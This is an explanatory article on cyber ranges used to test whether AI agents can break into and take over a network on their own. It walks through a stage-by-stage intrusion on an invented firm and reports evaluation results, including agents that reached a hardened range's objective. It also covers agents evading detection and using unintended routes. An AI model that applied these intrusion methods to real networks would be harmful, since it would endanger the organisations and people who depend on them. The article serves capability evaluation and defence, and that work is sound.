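# Cyber ranges for testing whether AI agents can carry out a full network intrusion

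## What a cyber range is and what an intrusion consists of

A cyber range is an isolated network of several real or virtual machines on which people or programs can run attacks without harming anyone outside it, while observers record what happens. Most ranges exist to train people. The *cyber range* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a safe environment for hands-on training and exercises. The Swedish Defence Research Agency's range, Crate, has hosted national and international exercises since 2008, according to *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026). Its operators describe a network in a formal language, and software turns the description into connected virtual machines (computers that exist as software on a larger computer). The operators can restore the whole network to an earlier state from a stored snapshot.

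Government institutes, AI developers and university groups now also use such networks to test whether an AI agent (a language model that can run commands) can break into an organisation's network and take control of it without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two OpenAI models did this in every completed run on a network with strong security settings. The significance of such a result depends on what the network contained and what the agent had to do there.

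### Challenges, single machines, emulated networks and simulations

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a puzzle in which the designers hide a string of text, the flag, on a vulnerable server, and the player has to exploit a weakness to read it. Grading takes one string comparison, which Ghanem (2025) describes in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* as a main attraction of the format for evaluators. The usual categories include web exploitation, reverse engineering, cryptography and forensics. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) draws 240 such challenges from four public collections.

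A single vulnerable machine is closer to ordinary computing. It has a complete operating system with services, files and accounts, and a route from the network to administrator's rights. The attack may take several stages, but they all happen on one host. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), describes this as vertical movement, in which the attacker gains more rights within one system and does not need to use anything gained there on another. Putting such a target on a private network does not make it a range. For example, *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepRed, a benchmark that supplies an attacker machine, terminal tools and an isolated network, with a single challenge as the target.

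An emulated multi-host network is a cyber range in the strict sense. It runs real operating systems and services, usually in virtual machines or in containers, which are lighter and share one operating-system core. A failed login therefore has a real cause, such as a wrong password or a stopped service, and the attacker has to work out which from error messages that are often unhelpful.

A simulator models the network as abstract states and actions instead of running real software. A host might be a row of attributes, and an attack might be a menu entry that succeeds with a set probability. Simulators are fast, which suits researchers who train agents by trial and error. *NASimEmu* (2023) tested an agent trained by trial and error in a simulator on an emulated network of ten virtual hosts. The agent reached the sensitive machine within 17 steps, though some actions failed because real connections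 are sometimes unreliable, which the simulator did not model. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) recommends that designers check their models against emulation. The gap between a simulator and a real network is even wider for language-model agents, because testing them is largely about whether they can interpret untidy output, which simulators don't produce.

The vocabulary for cyber ranges is not settled. A 2013 review of ranges, which *Recommendations for Model-Driven Paradigms for Integrated Approaches to Cyber Defense* (2017) summarises, uses "emulation" for the software layer that lets fixed hardware take on a new layout for each experiment. News reports use terms more loosely. For example, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) calls Zero Energy a simulated network, but it is an emulation because it runs real Windows systems.

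### Segments, domains and endpoint protection

Few organisations let every machine on their network connect to every other. Segmentation divides a network into zones, and firewalls between the zones pass only the connections that administrators have permitted. To enter a closed zone, an attacker must first control a host that the firewall lets through, then relay traffic through it. Typical CTF infrastructure lacks this obstacle. Ghanem describes it as a handful of containers, all visible to one another, so a quick scan shows the player roughly what the network contains. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) restricts which machines can reach each other so that an agent has to reason about relays, and it adds services that have no vulnerability.

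Many organisations manage their Windows machines with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for accounts and permissions. Its basic unit is the domain, a set of users and machines that share one directory. A server called the domain controller holds the directory and checks logins, so one password works across the domain, and whoever controls the domain controller controls every account in the domain. One or more domains make up a forest. Domains in the same forest trust each other by default, meaning that each recognises logins from the others, though permissions still determine what those logins can access. Separate forests have no such trust unless administrators create it, so a forest is a stronger boundary than a domain. Zero Energy has three forests, for the corporate, management and research parts of an imaginary company.

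Endpoint protection is software on each host that watches files and running programs, blocks what it recognises as malicious and raises alerts. A block can deprive the attacker of a tool or a foothold. An alert has no effect on the attacker unless a person or a system acts on it, and in many ranges neither does. According to Help Net Security, Zero Energy ran automated endpoint protection but had no security team and no human or AI response to incidents. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), which tests agents in a live Active Directory network, still counts endpoint protection as part of the friction that a realistic test needs, along with interdependent services and a tangle of credentials.

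### One intrusion, stage by stage

For example, an invented firm designs water pumps. Its network has five hosts in three segments, and the attacker wants the drawings of next year's pumps.

| Host | Segment | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | Outer, open to the internet | Ordering portal for customers |
| File server | Office | Shared folders; receives a nightly copy of the orders |
| Maintenance workstation | Office | Upkeep of the other machines |
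| Domain controller | Office | Accounts and logins for the office segment |
| Design server | Research | Drawings; accepts connections from the maintenance workstation only |

*Reconnaissance.* Only the web server is reachable from outside. The attacker has to learn which services it offers, what software they run, and what the public pages reveal. The portal's help page names an employee for customers to write to about technical problems, though the name doesn't seem useful yet.

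*Initial access.* An outdated component of the portal lets the attacker run commands on the web server, which becomes the foothold. The commands run under the web software's limited account. The attacker must then find out what that account is allowed to do and which other hosts respond to connections from the web server. The file server responds but the design server doesn't, which could mean that a firewall is blocking the connection or that the machine doesn't exist. Some tests skip everything up to this point and start with the attacker already inside, which is called assumed breach. Ghanem said in 2025 that AISI's ranges did this because attackers have many ways of getting in.

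*Privilege escalation.* The web server sends the day's orders to the file server every night, so it must have a way to log in there. The attacker's limited account cannot read the settings of that job, so the attacker looks for a weakness in the web server's configuration and uses it to gain administrator rights. These rights apply only to the web server, but they let the attacker read the job's settings.

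*Credential discovery.* The settings contain the name and password of a service account, which is an account for a program rather than a person. These are of little use until the attacker knows where they are valid. The account belongs to the office domain, so the file server will accept it, and the domain controller will let it look up names in the directory. It can't change anything there, so an attacker who focuses on the domain controller because it seems the most valuable target could waste the rest of the run.

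*Lateral movement.* The attacker relays a connection through the web server and logs in to the file server, which holds an old list of passwords, all since changed, and a handover note with the maintenance workstation's local password. According to the note, only the person who runs the customer portal can access the design server, but the note doesn't name that person. Three people have sessions open on the workstation. The attacker can tell which of them runs the portal from the name on the help page, which the attacker read from outside the network at the start.

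*Objective.* The attacker uses that session to open the design server and copy the drawings. In a range, the designers would put a marked file on that server or check for some other effect. The objective in Zero Energy was the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password in the research domain.

These stages are kinds of work, and in a real intrusion the attacker moves back and forth among them. On the workstation, for example, the attacker was again looking for rights and logins. Many studies, including the one by Liu and colleagues, call everything after the foothold "post-exploitation".

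### How a language-model agent attacks a network

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot act on a network by itself. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes PentestGPT as an early system in which a human operator had to carry out the model's suggestions and report the results back. In an agent, a program usually called a scaffold or harness does that job. The harness gives the model an objective and a description of its tools, and the model replies with a command. The harness runs the command on the attacker machine, commonly a virtual machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. It then adds the output, including any errors, to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the agent reaches the objective, gives up or runs out of budget.

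Some harnesses split the work among several roles. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026), a study for Canada's AI safety institute, examines a system in which an orchestrator writes plans, an executor runs them, and a validator checks the output against a success criterion and decides whether to continue, retry or stop. The same model serves as both orchestrator and validator, so errors can go unnoticed. In some runs, the validator treated a program starting on another host as proof that it had contacted its operator.

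A model can take in only so much text at once, and a long intrusion produces far more, so the harness has to shorten old output, drop it or keep notes outside the conversation. After each task, Lohrasbi and colleagues' system extracts what it has learned and stores it in a knowledge base. CTFAgent, one of the systems He and colleagues survey, keeps its long-term plan in a separate tree of tasks. Whether the agent still has the employee's name from the pump firm's help page when it reaches the workstation may depend as much on the harness as on the model.

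The token budget limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write in one run. The total grows quickly because the model rereads its whole history at every call. An agent with 50,000 tokens of history uses 50 million in a thousand calls, however short its commands. According to Help Net Security, the median run in which GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* capped its CTF attempts at $3 each.

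### Why success on single challenges does not settle the matter

He et al. note that a CTF player can assume that the target has already been identified, that it has a vulnerability, and that nobody is defending it. In a network, the attacker must find the few useful hosts among many useless ones, without knowing whether a given host will help them get further.

The number of steps also affects how hard an intrusion is to complete. If an intrusion took 32 independent steps and an agent had one try at each, with a 95% chance of success, it would finish with probability 0.95³² ≈ 0.19. In a range, however, the steps are not independent and the agent may try again. In what *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) calls a static range, where the environment changes only in response to the participant, another try uses up only budget. The agent's success rate on first attempts therefore matters less than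 whether it notices a failure and finds the cause.

The agents that Lohrasbi and colleagues tested were often poor at this. Their harder scenario began with administrator's rights on a jump server, a machine through which staff enter a protected zone. An expert had divided the task into ten ordered subtasks, but even with that list, no agent reached the last three. In one recurring error, an agent assumed that a credential for one domain account would also work for another, then changed tools without questioning that assumption. There were exceptions. In the easier scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 dropped a failing method of obtaining credentials, tried another and completed the objective. Other language models made these diagnoses from the logs, without human confirmation, and the agents ran on models that are now about a year old. But the study examined only the best run in each configuration,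 so these failures occurred in the strongest attempts.

Information scattered across hosts is a separate difficulty. Ghanem gives the example of a suspicious-looking PDF in one part of the network that reveals how another part is built. An agent that reads the PDF, finds nothing to exploit and moves on has made no technical error, but it may still fail an hour later because it lacks the information the PDF contained. Challenges that fit on one server seldom allow this kind of failure.

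Test results show this gap, and also that it can change. He and colleagues cite PentestEval, a 2025 benchmark on which agents averaged 0.41 on the separate stages of an intrusion, while fully autonomous agents completed fewer than 6% of full engagements. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model scored 73% on expert-level CTFs and completed a 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts. That range was a weaker network than the one that newer models solved every time in December.

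Failing to finish a range also does not show that an agent lacks the skills needed for the later steps, because an agent that gets stuck is never tested on them. Mythos Preview did not finish AISI's range for industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment.

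## Deciding what the test must show and designing the network

In April 2026, AISI judged that Claude Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it had access to the network. Each qualification reflects The Last Ones, the range on which AISI had tested the model. The range has about 20 hosts in four subnets (blocks of network addresses), according to NIST. The model started with network access, no one defended the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended system.

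AISI fitted its claim to a range that already existed. Designers of a new range can instead begin by writing down the claim they want a result to support. That claim determines where the agent starts, what it has to achieve, which defences it meets and what it knows beforehand.

### Four choices that follow from the claim

To support a claim that an agent can break into companies from the internet, a test must start the agent outside the network with only what a stranger would have. If the claim is about what happens after an employee opens a malicious attachment, the test can assume a breach and start the agent inside. Starting inside also makes it easier to test the later stages, because an agent that starts outside may use up its budget at the outer firewall.

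A description of an "inside" start needs to include the agent's level of access. The agent may be able to reach internal machines without having a login, or it may have an ordinary employee's login or administrator's rights on one host. On Zero Energy, a faulty router setting gave the agents access to internal systems but no logins. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI will test outside and inside starts separately in the next version. The starting state also includes anything earlier intruders left behind. Two scenarios in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* contain malware and backdoors from a previous attack, which a new attacker might find and use.

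The test's objective should be the harm described in the claim, in a form that a program can check. In the pump firm's network, the attacker took the drawings without controlling the domain controller, so a test that ended with control of the domain controller would have measured a different intrusion. Zero Energy's objective, an administrator's password in its stored form, is easy to check, but Help Net Security lists its narrowness among the limits of the result. An agent that meets this objective has the means to control the research domain but has not yet found the valuable research or moved any of it out of the network.

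To support claims about hardened networks, a range needs patches and strict permissions, which remove attack routes. Alerts must have some consequence, even if only a lower score, if the range is meant to support claims about evading detection. Defences also help distinguish between the most capable models. AISI expects undefended ranges to become too easy for this, since every model that finishes gets the same score.

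An agent does not have to work out what the designers have already told it. A network diagram replaces much of the reconnaissance, and the ordered subtasks that Lohrasbi and colleagues gave their agents replaced much of the planning. On Zero Energy, the agents received only the objective, so their successes support a broader claim about autonomy.

### Turning OpenAI's Critical level into a test

OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability is a good claim to work through, because a Critical finding can hold up a model's training. Under the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model at the lower level, High, until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards while the model is still in development, so evaluators need the test ready before the model is finished.

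OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The exploit condition: without human help, the model finds and exploits zero-days (flaws that the software's makers do not know about) of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems.
- The attack condition: the model devises and executes "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a high-level goal.

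A cyber range is a poor test of the exploit condition because one network contains only a few products, and evaluators can test each of them separately at less expense. A range is a much better test of the attack condition, whose wording determines most of the design.

| Words in the attack condition | What they fix | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| "end-to-end" | Starting position | A start outside the network, with no login and no foothold |
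| "cyberattacks" | Objective | A harmful effect that a program can check, such as stolen research or a stopped process |
| "hardened targets" | Defences | Current patches, strict permissions and working endpoint protection, on more than one network |
| "only a high level desired goal" | Information | The goal in a sentence, with no diagram, subtasks or hints |
| "novel strategies" | Weaknesses | No route that the designers planted or that a public write-up describes |

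"Novel" and "hardened" need definitions before anyone runs the test. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's High level, which already covers automated end-to-end operations against "reasonably hardened targets". For attacks on networks, the difference between the two levels therefore depends on novelty and on the word "reasonably".

The published findings on GPT-6 Astra show how much room this leaves for interpretation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached Critical. In expert-led tests, it had broken out of a hardened browser to run commands on the underlying machine, and had gone from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system. These results and the exploit benchmarks OpenAI cites bear on the exploit condition. The announcement describes no test on a network range. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a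 security company that evaluated the model with OpenAI, concludes that its capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular also reports a browser exploit, but its test had switched off the sandbox, the barrier between web content and the rest of the machine. The two companies may have meant different things by "hardened".

The design also depends on whether evaluators want to establish a capability or rule it out. In August 2026, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and in September it said that the model had it. To rule out a capability, evaluators need the agent to fail a test easier than the claimed task, for example one where it starts inside the network with a large budget and a diagram. To establish the capability, they need it to pass a test at least as hard as the claimed task. Zero Energy came closer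 to the attack condition than anything in OpenAI's announcement, but its agents in effect started inside the network, so their success does not establish the "end-to-end" part of that condition.

### A planted path or none

AISI describes its earlier ranges as hosts, services and vulnerabilities that experts arranged into sequential attack chains. The designers of such a range know that a route exists because they built it, so an agent that fails has failed at something possible, and the designers can see from the logs where it stopped. A success shows that the agent can find and follow a chain of weaknesses that an expert thought of, but not how often real networks contain such a chain. Designers may also plant weaknesses in their textbook form, which probably appears many times in a model's training data.

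A success is stronger evidence when there is no planted path, as on Zero Energy, because the agent cannot have followed a trail left by the designers. Irregular applies the same principle to individual targets in its FrontierCyber suite, which uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware and gives the model a verifiable objective. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). But a solution may exploit either a new vulnerability or a known one in a realistic configuration, so someone has to read the solutions to find out how many count towards OpenAI's exploit condition. One that would count used a flaw still present in the latest release of a widely deployed database system.

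Failures are much harder to interpret without a planted path. Neither model solved any of FrontierCyber's hardest challenges, which could mean that the models are too weak or that some of the targets have no flaw that anyone could find and exploit. Likewise, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy network became informative only when the two Astra models got through, because their success proved that a route existed. If all three had failed, AISI could not have known whether the network was secure or the agents were too weak.

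Leaving out the planted path also does not resolve other doubts. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes him as saying that they are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Those doubts concern the defences and how typical the network was, and they would apply equally to a test with a planted path.

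A planted attack path is better for ruling out a capability and for tracking progress between models, while a network without one gives stronger evidence that a capability exists. Designers can combine the two by planting one difficult route, keeping it secret and accepting any other route that works. A failure then still counts as evidence against the capability, because the network is known to contain a working route, and evaluators can check which route the agent took in each success.

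### Ghanem's case for a new kind of range

Whether or not evaluators plant a path, the agent has to work through the rest of the network, and most of Ghanem's February 2025 talk is about what that network should contain. AISI had started with CTF challenges, some adapted from public ones and others custom-made. Ghanem acknowledged that evaluators could fix each weakness of the CTF format separately, by adding a monitor or some useless hosts, or by moving the challenge to another operating system, but AISI mostly chose to build from scratch instead.

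Ghanem wanted a mixture of operating systems, since CTF challenges run almost entirely on Linux servers, while corporate networks depend on Windows and some industrial equipment runs specialised real-time systems. He also wanted firewalls between the hosts, so that an agent would have to backtrack and use something it learned in one part of the network in another. The network should also contain substantial false leads. Ghanem said that sorting through these is very boring, which is why CTF designers leave them out, but he suspected that models get stuck on this kind of work and differ most from people in how they handle it.

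Clues spread across hosts, like the PDF in Ghanem's earlier example, require someone to design the network as a whole. A tool that assembles ranges from a stock of attack methods can produce many different paths but has difficulty producing a coherent story. Ghanem also wanted realistic monitoring, and said he would probably check first whether an agent could avoid detection. The test should measure an effect, such as whether the agent got data out of the network or changed the behaviour of an imitated industrial controller, rather than whether it found a hidden string.

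Existing ranges did not meet these requirements. Ranges built to train people often restrict what the player can do, because they are meant to demonstrate a particular vulnerability, and they do little to obscure what to try next. Ranges built for older AI were designed around the reinforcement-learning systems of the early 2020s (programs that learn by trial and error) or around largely scripted tools, and they leave out the realistic detail that causes language-model agents the most trouble. Ghanem said better ranges were scarce because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks, which he thought was probably a good thing.

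In the talk, Ghanem argues from experience and reports no experiment. He did not, for instance, compare agents on the same network with and without red herrings, so the size of the effect is unknown. AISI had also not achieved everything on his list fourteen months later, when its post on Mythos Preview described ranges without active defenders, defensive tooling or any penalty for alerts.

### Containers or virtual machines

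These requirements largely decide what the range runs on. Inspect, AISI's software for testing models, already supported groups of containers on a flat network. Ghanem's team could have added tools that approximate firewalls between the containers, but these would not have let it run other operating systems or monitor the network realistically. The team instead built the network from virtual machines, which run on a hypervisor installed on powerful physical servers.

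Containers share their server's kernel, so containers on a Linux server can run only Linux software, and a Windows domain controller needs a virtual machine. The shared kernel also limits which attacks a range can safely include, because an agent that exploits a kernel flaw may gain control of the server and every other container on it.

A container can start in seconds, while a virtual machine has to boot a complete operating system and needs its own memory. A Windows domain takes even longer to start, because its machines have to find the domain controller and start their services in a workable order. These delays and memory needs matter more when evaluators want hundreds of runs, each on a fresh copy of the network. For testing Linux web applications, containers are nearly as realistic as virtual machines.

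Container-based sets tend to have small targets, even when they are called cyber ranges. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes ten ranges built on Docker, a container system, with 14 challenges in total. One, taken from a public collection of vulnerable machines, is much closer to a single vulnerable machine than to an office network. The agent guesses a password for a WordPress site and then gains more rights on the server.

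Virtual machines can also make a test network less realistic. Credential Guard is a Windows feature that uses virtualisation to keep login secrets where even an administrator cannot easily read them. In a virtual machine, it needs one layer of virtualisation to run inside another. According to Help Net Security, this worked badly on Zero Energy, so AISI turned the feature off. Credentials were therefore less protected than on a physical network with otherwise identical settings, which matters because much lateral movement depends on them.

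Virtual machines no longer require much manual setup. In *Automating GOAD and Live Malware Labs*, a guide from the monitoring company Elastic, Palmer and Chen use a free tool called Ludus to create a Windows network with several domains, and a separate Linux network, from a single configuration file. A range can also use containers for its Linux web services and virtual machines for Windows.

### Building the network, step by step

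The design starts with a written plan, before any machine is set up. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark in which agents investigate a past attack, keeps its blueprint separate from the working system and the graders' checklist. The blueprint states the scenario's purpose, the software involved and the attack chain, so every part built later has a reason to be there. Human experts audit the results at key steps. The same method works for a range that agents attack, as the pump firm example shows.

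Its designers would begin with the topology, which covers the hosts, the segments they belong to and the connections the firewalls allow. The most important decision would be to let the design server accept connections only from the maintenance workstation. Adding segments can make a network harder to get through without adding hosts, since the agent may have to set up more relays. The enterprise scenario in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* has about as many hosts as The Last Ones, roughly 20, but divides them among seven segments instead of four.

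Identities come next, because services run under accounts and most of the route consists of finding out which account works where. The designers create the employees, the service account for the nightly copy and the workstation's local account, and decide what each may do. The employee named on the portal's help page must also have the open session on the workstation and access to the design server. If someone later changes the name in only one of these places, the clue stops working and the range may become unsolvable.

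The services should actually do the jobs they appear to do. If the web server copies its orders to a file server every night, it has an ordinary reason to hold a login for that server. The attacker can infer that the login exists, as in a real intrusion, which tests much more than finding a password in a conspicuously named text file.

Designers can use real security flaws or invent their own. *SecRespond* includes only publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes, while the benchmark by Liu and colleagues combines real vulnerabilities with synthetic ones embedded in realistic applications. Real flaws make the test more representative, but the model's training data may include a description of the exploit. Invented flaws avoid that problem but may not resemble anything a real programmer would write.

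Decoy hosts need about as much care as the hosts on the route. An agent can easily dismiss a print server that does nothing and contains no files. A convincing decoy has working software, ordinary documents and perhaps a login that no longer works anywhere. Each decoy is also another machine where the designers could accidentally leave a real weakness.

Evaluators need monitoring to record each run, and it can also serve as a defence. Palmer and Chen install monitoring software on every virtual machine but set it to detect attacks without blocking them, because they want to find out whether detection rules work. A test of hardened defences would need blocking switched on. The evaluators' records should be out of the agent's reach. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, the monitoring machines are on a subnet that no agent can enter, so that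 nothing disturbs the logs.

Someone then has to solve the range by hand on a fresh copy, preferably someone who didn't help design it. This shows that every step works and that the clues are sufficient, and it provides a human completion time for comparison. If the range has no planted path, there is no solution to rehearse, but the builders can still check that the services work, that a legitimate administrator can reach the objective, and that the firewalls block what they should.

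The last step is to look for routes that nobody intended. Suppose the pump firm's service account can also log in to the maintenance workstation because a designer put it in the wrong group. The attacker can then skip the file server and the handover note, and the range no longer tests whether an agent can find and use them. Builders can look for such mistakes by listing what every account can reach and trying connections from each segment to every other. Having outside experts review the design also helps, but it cannot reveal mistakes made in building the network. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, relying partly on another outlet's summary, reports that the NCSC reviewed Zero Energy's design and found no complete route to the objective. AISI's own review missed the router fault that let the agents disguise their connections as internal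 ones.

Designers find some unintended routes only when they run agents. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested found valid vulnerabilities that were not on the benchmark's list, including a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a program for generating images, that let an attacker write files where they should not have been able to. A run that uses such a route still counts if the claim is that an agent can reach the objective by any means, and it is perhaps more impressive than the intended solution. But if the purpose is to compare models along a fixed chain of steps, the designers have to close the route and retest the earlier models on the corrected version.

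## Reusing ranges built for people: national facilities and hacking-training platforms

Few people can build a range to the standard just described, so evaluators have good reason to consider existing ones. Armed forces and research laboratories have run large ranges since the late 2000s, and hacking-training sites offer free or cheap access to vulnerable machines. Ghanem thought ranges built for human trainees were too restrictive for AISI's purposes. His criticism applies well to the training sites, while the big military exercises have other drawbacks.

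### National and military ranges

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, started the National Cyber Range in the late 2000s so that researchers could test security technology on large, realistic networks. A central aim was for software to build each test network, run the experiment and wipe the machines for the next group. In 2012, DARPA handed the range to the Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office that oversees the US military's test facilities. The US Army developed the Persistent Cyber Training Environment for US Cyber Command as an online training platform where military cyber teams can practise from their own bases all year round.

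In Europe, much of this activity runs through CR14, a high-security range in Tallinn that belongs to Estonia's defence ministry. NATO holds its Cyber Coalition exercise there every year. The seven-day exercise in 2026 involved about 1,800 soldiers and civilians from 34 countries, most connecting from home, according to The Irish Times (2026). Each national team defended a digital version of its own country's systems against NATO hackers playing the enemy. The Irish teams had to protect a classified network, satellite communications and the electricity grid.

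Defence Cyber Marvel, a British exercise, is larger. In February 2026, it used over 5,000 virtual systems on CR14 and Amazon's cloud, according to Garside's *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*, a supplier's account. More than 2,500 people from 29 countries took part, and up to 40 teams defended networks for five days. NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn organises Locked Shields, which has more physical equipment. For the 2026 exercise, the Sans Institute, a training body, prepared a power-generation system with close to 70 physical industrial devices and 100 virtual machines for 16 teams to defend, according to Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*.

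Alan Sewell, one of Cyber Coalition's lead planners, confirmed to The Irish Times that it does not yet use AI. The newspaper reports that security and ethical concerns make the planners hesitate. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems Cyber Range* (2026), a fact sheet for a US energy range known as ARIES, lists protecting the grid from AI among the questions the range can be used to answer, but describes no tests of AI agents. Researchers have tested agents on Crate, the Swedish defence range, but those agents responded to intrusions rather than carrying them out. Armed forces could also test AI attackers without announcing it, so public accounts cannot show how common such tests are.

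### What an evaluator could borrow from them

The organisers of these exercises have already solved some of an evaluator's problems. They keep live attacks away from real networks, and they can change conditions for everyone at once. At Defence Cyber Marvel, each team could see only its own monitoring data, and on the second day the organisers opened another network to all the teams by changing one setting. A neutral group watched and scored every team. The monitoring system took in 800,000 events per second at its peak, far more than a test with one agent would produce.

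Industrial equipment is the hardest part to find elsewhere. At Locked Shields, an attack can throttle a turbine or open a breaker, with physical effects that anyone can observe. ARIES can connect an emulated utility network to real grid equipment, including megawatt-scale batteries. ARIES is also easier to get access to than an exercise like Locked Shields, because the laboratory invites companies and universities to bring their own test cases and lets users reserve equipment and add their own devices.

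Repeated runs are the main difficulty. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours for Zero Energy, so ten runs in a row would take more than six days. That is longer than Defence Cyber Marvel, which lasts five days and takes place once a year. Evaluators can save time by running copies of virtual machines in parallel. This doesn't work for physical equipment like a turbine controller, which also can't be repaired by restoring a snapshot if an agent damages it.

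Exercise organisers also adjust the defences so that trainees have something to do. At Defence Cyber Marvel, the endpoint protection raised alerts but did not block attacks for most of the event. The organisers switched off its memory scanning because it would have found most of the attackers' implants, and Garside writes that this "would rather spoil the game". The defending teams could turn everything on only towards the end, when the attackers had a firm foothold. Success under those conditions would not show that an agent could attack a hardened network. The scores cover how well the defenders kept systems running, detected attacks, reported incidents and restored services, so an evaluator would need a separate record of how far the attacker got.

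Human defenders work at a human pace and change their networks as they go. Two teams that start with the same network may have very different ones by the afternoon, which makes it hard to compare two models fairly. But Zero Energy lacked human defenders, and an exercise with 40 defending teams could provide 40 attempts against them in a single week. The teams would differ in skill, and the organisers would have to accept an AI attacker, but an evaluator would probably struggle to find so many defenders elsewhere.

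A classified military range may also be unable to connect to a company's model over the internet, and the developer may not want to install an unreleased model on someone else's computers. The results of any test may stay secret, which would prevent outsiders from checking what the network contained.

### Practice machines and their published solutions

Hack The Box and TryHackMe are websites where people practise attacks on vulnerable machines, and VulnHub distributes similar machines for anyone to download. Most of these targets are single hosts, though Hack The Box now also sells a range for AI agents. Their great advantage is that many people have already tried them, so an evaluator can learn how hard they are for people without paying testers, as a private range would require. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) puts Hack The Box's active users at over 670,000 and gives the number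 who had completed each target it used.

Early agents did poorly on this kind of exercise. *AutoPenBench* (2024), by Gioacchini and colleagues, is a purpose-built benchmark in the same style. It has 33 tasks, according to *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), a survey of AI agents in cyberattacks. Its fully autonomous agent had limited success on both the simple tasks and the more realistic ones, and randomness in the model made the agent unreliable. *AutoPentest* (2025) tested an agent based on GPT-4o on three Hack The Box machines. The agent did about as well as ordinary ChatGPT with the same model, and it tended to repeat itself on longer tasks.

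Later results vary widely. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested four models on ten Hack The Box machines. The testers told the agents what kinds of vulnerability were present and which intermediate steps to complete, and allowed ten attempts. No model fully compromised any machine, although on average they completed between 41% and 54% of the steps. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 13 machines from Hack The Box and VulnHub, each with 9 to 22 subtasks. Its new agent, PentestGPT v2, took full control of 12 in all three trials with GPT-5.2 and with Claude Opus 4.5. The best of four older agents managed 9 with the same models. The two studies used different machines, models and harnesses, so readers can infer little about a test's difficulty from its use of Hack The Box alone.

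The 12 out of 13 was also achieved on machines whose solutions are public. After Hack The Box retires a machine, players publish walkthroughs that describe every step to full control. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the walkthroughs may have been in the models' training data and may have inflated the scores. They argue that their agent's advantage over the others should carry over to new targets because it comes from better planning and memory.

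On a machine called Falafel, the original PentestGPT obtained an administrator's password in scrambled form and failed 47 times to unscramble it. PentestGPT v2 gave up on that approach sooner and looked for another way past the login page, which turned out to mishandle passwords of exactly that form. It is hard to tell whether this was good judgement about when to stop or whether the model reproduced the trick from a walkthrough in its training data. However, the agent failed on PlayerTwo, a retired machine with a custom communications protocol, which suggests that it was not simply reproducing known solutions.

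Newly released machines provide a better test because their solutions are not yet public. From May to August 2025, Deng and colleagues entered PentestGPT v2, running on Claude Opus 4.1, in a Hack The Box season, a competition on new machines whose solutions stay secret until it ends. It solved all four easy machines, all four medium ones, two of three hard ones and neither of the two in the top category, which placed it among the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. The result shows that the agent could solve most of a set without published solutions. The drop from 12 machines in the main test to 10 does not measure the effect of those solutions, because the model was older than those in the main test. Repeating the test on a later model would require a new season, because the 2025 machines now have published solutions too.

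Other attempts to deal with the problem are weaker. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, which includes tests of the original PentestGPT, describes asking the models whether they knew each machine and adding machines released after the models' training data ended. The models' answers are poor evidence, since a model may have learned a solution without connecting it to the machine's name. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* makes a similar criticism of disguising the targets, which stops a model from recognising a name but not from remembering the pattern of the attack. The review also says that using only recent targets merely delays the problem.

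*PentestEval* (2025) instead builds its own targets and keeps the tasks and answers private until the evaluation. It also gives every model the relevant vulnerability information, so that the test measures how well the model applies the information, not whether it remembers it. An evaluator who builds new targets loses the main benefits of a training platform, where the targets already exist and thousands of people have tried them.

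### GOAD, the practice network

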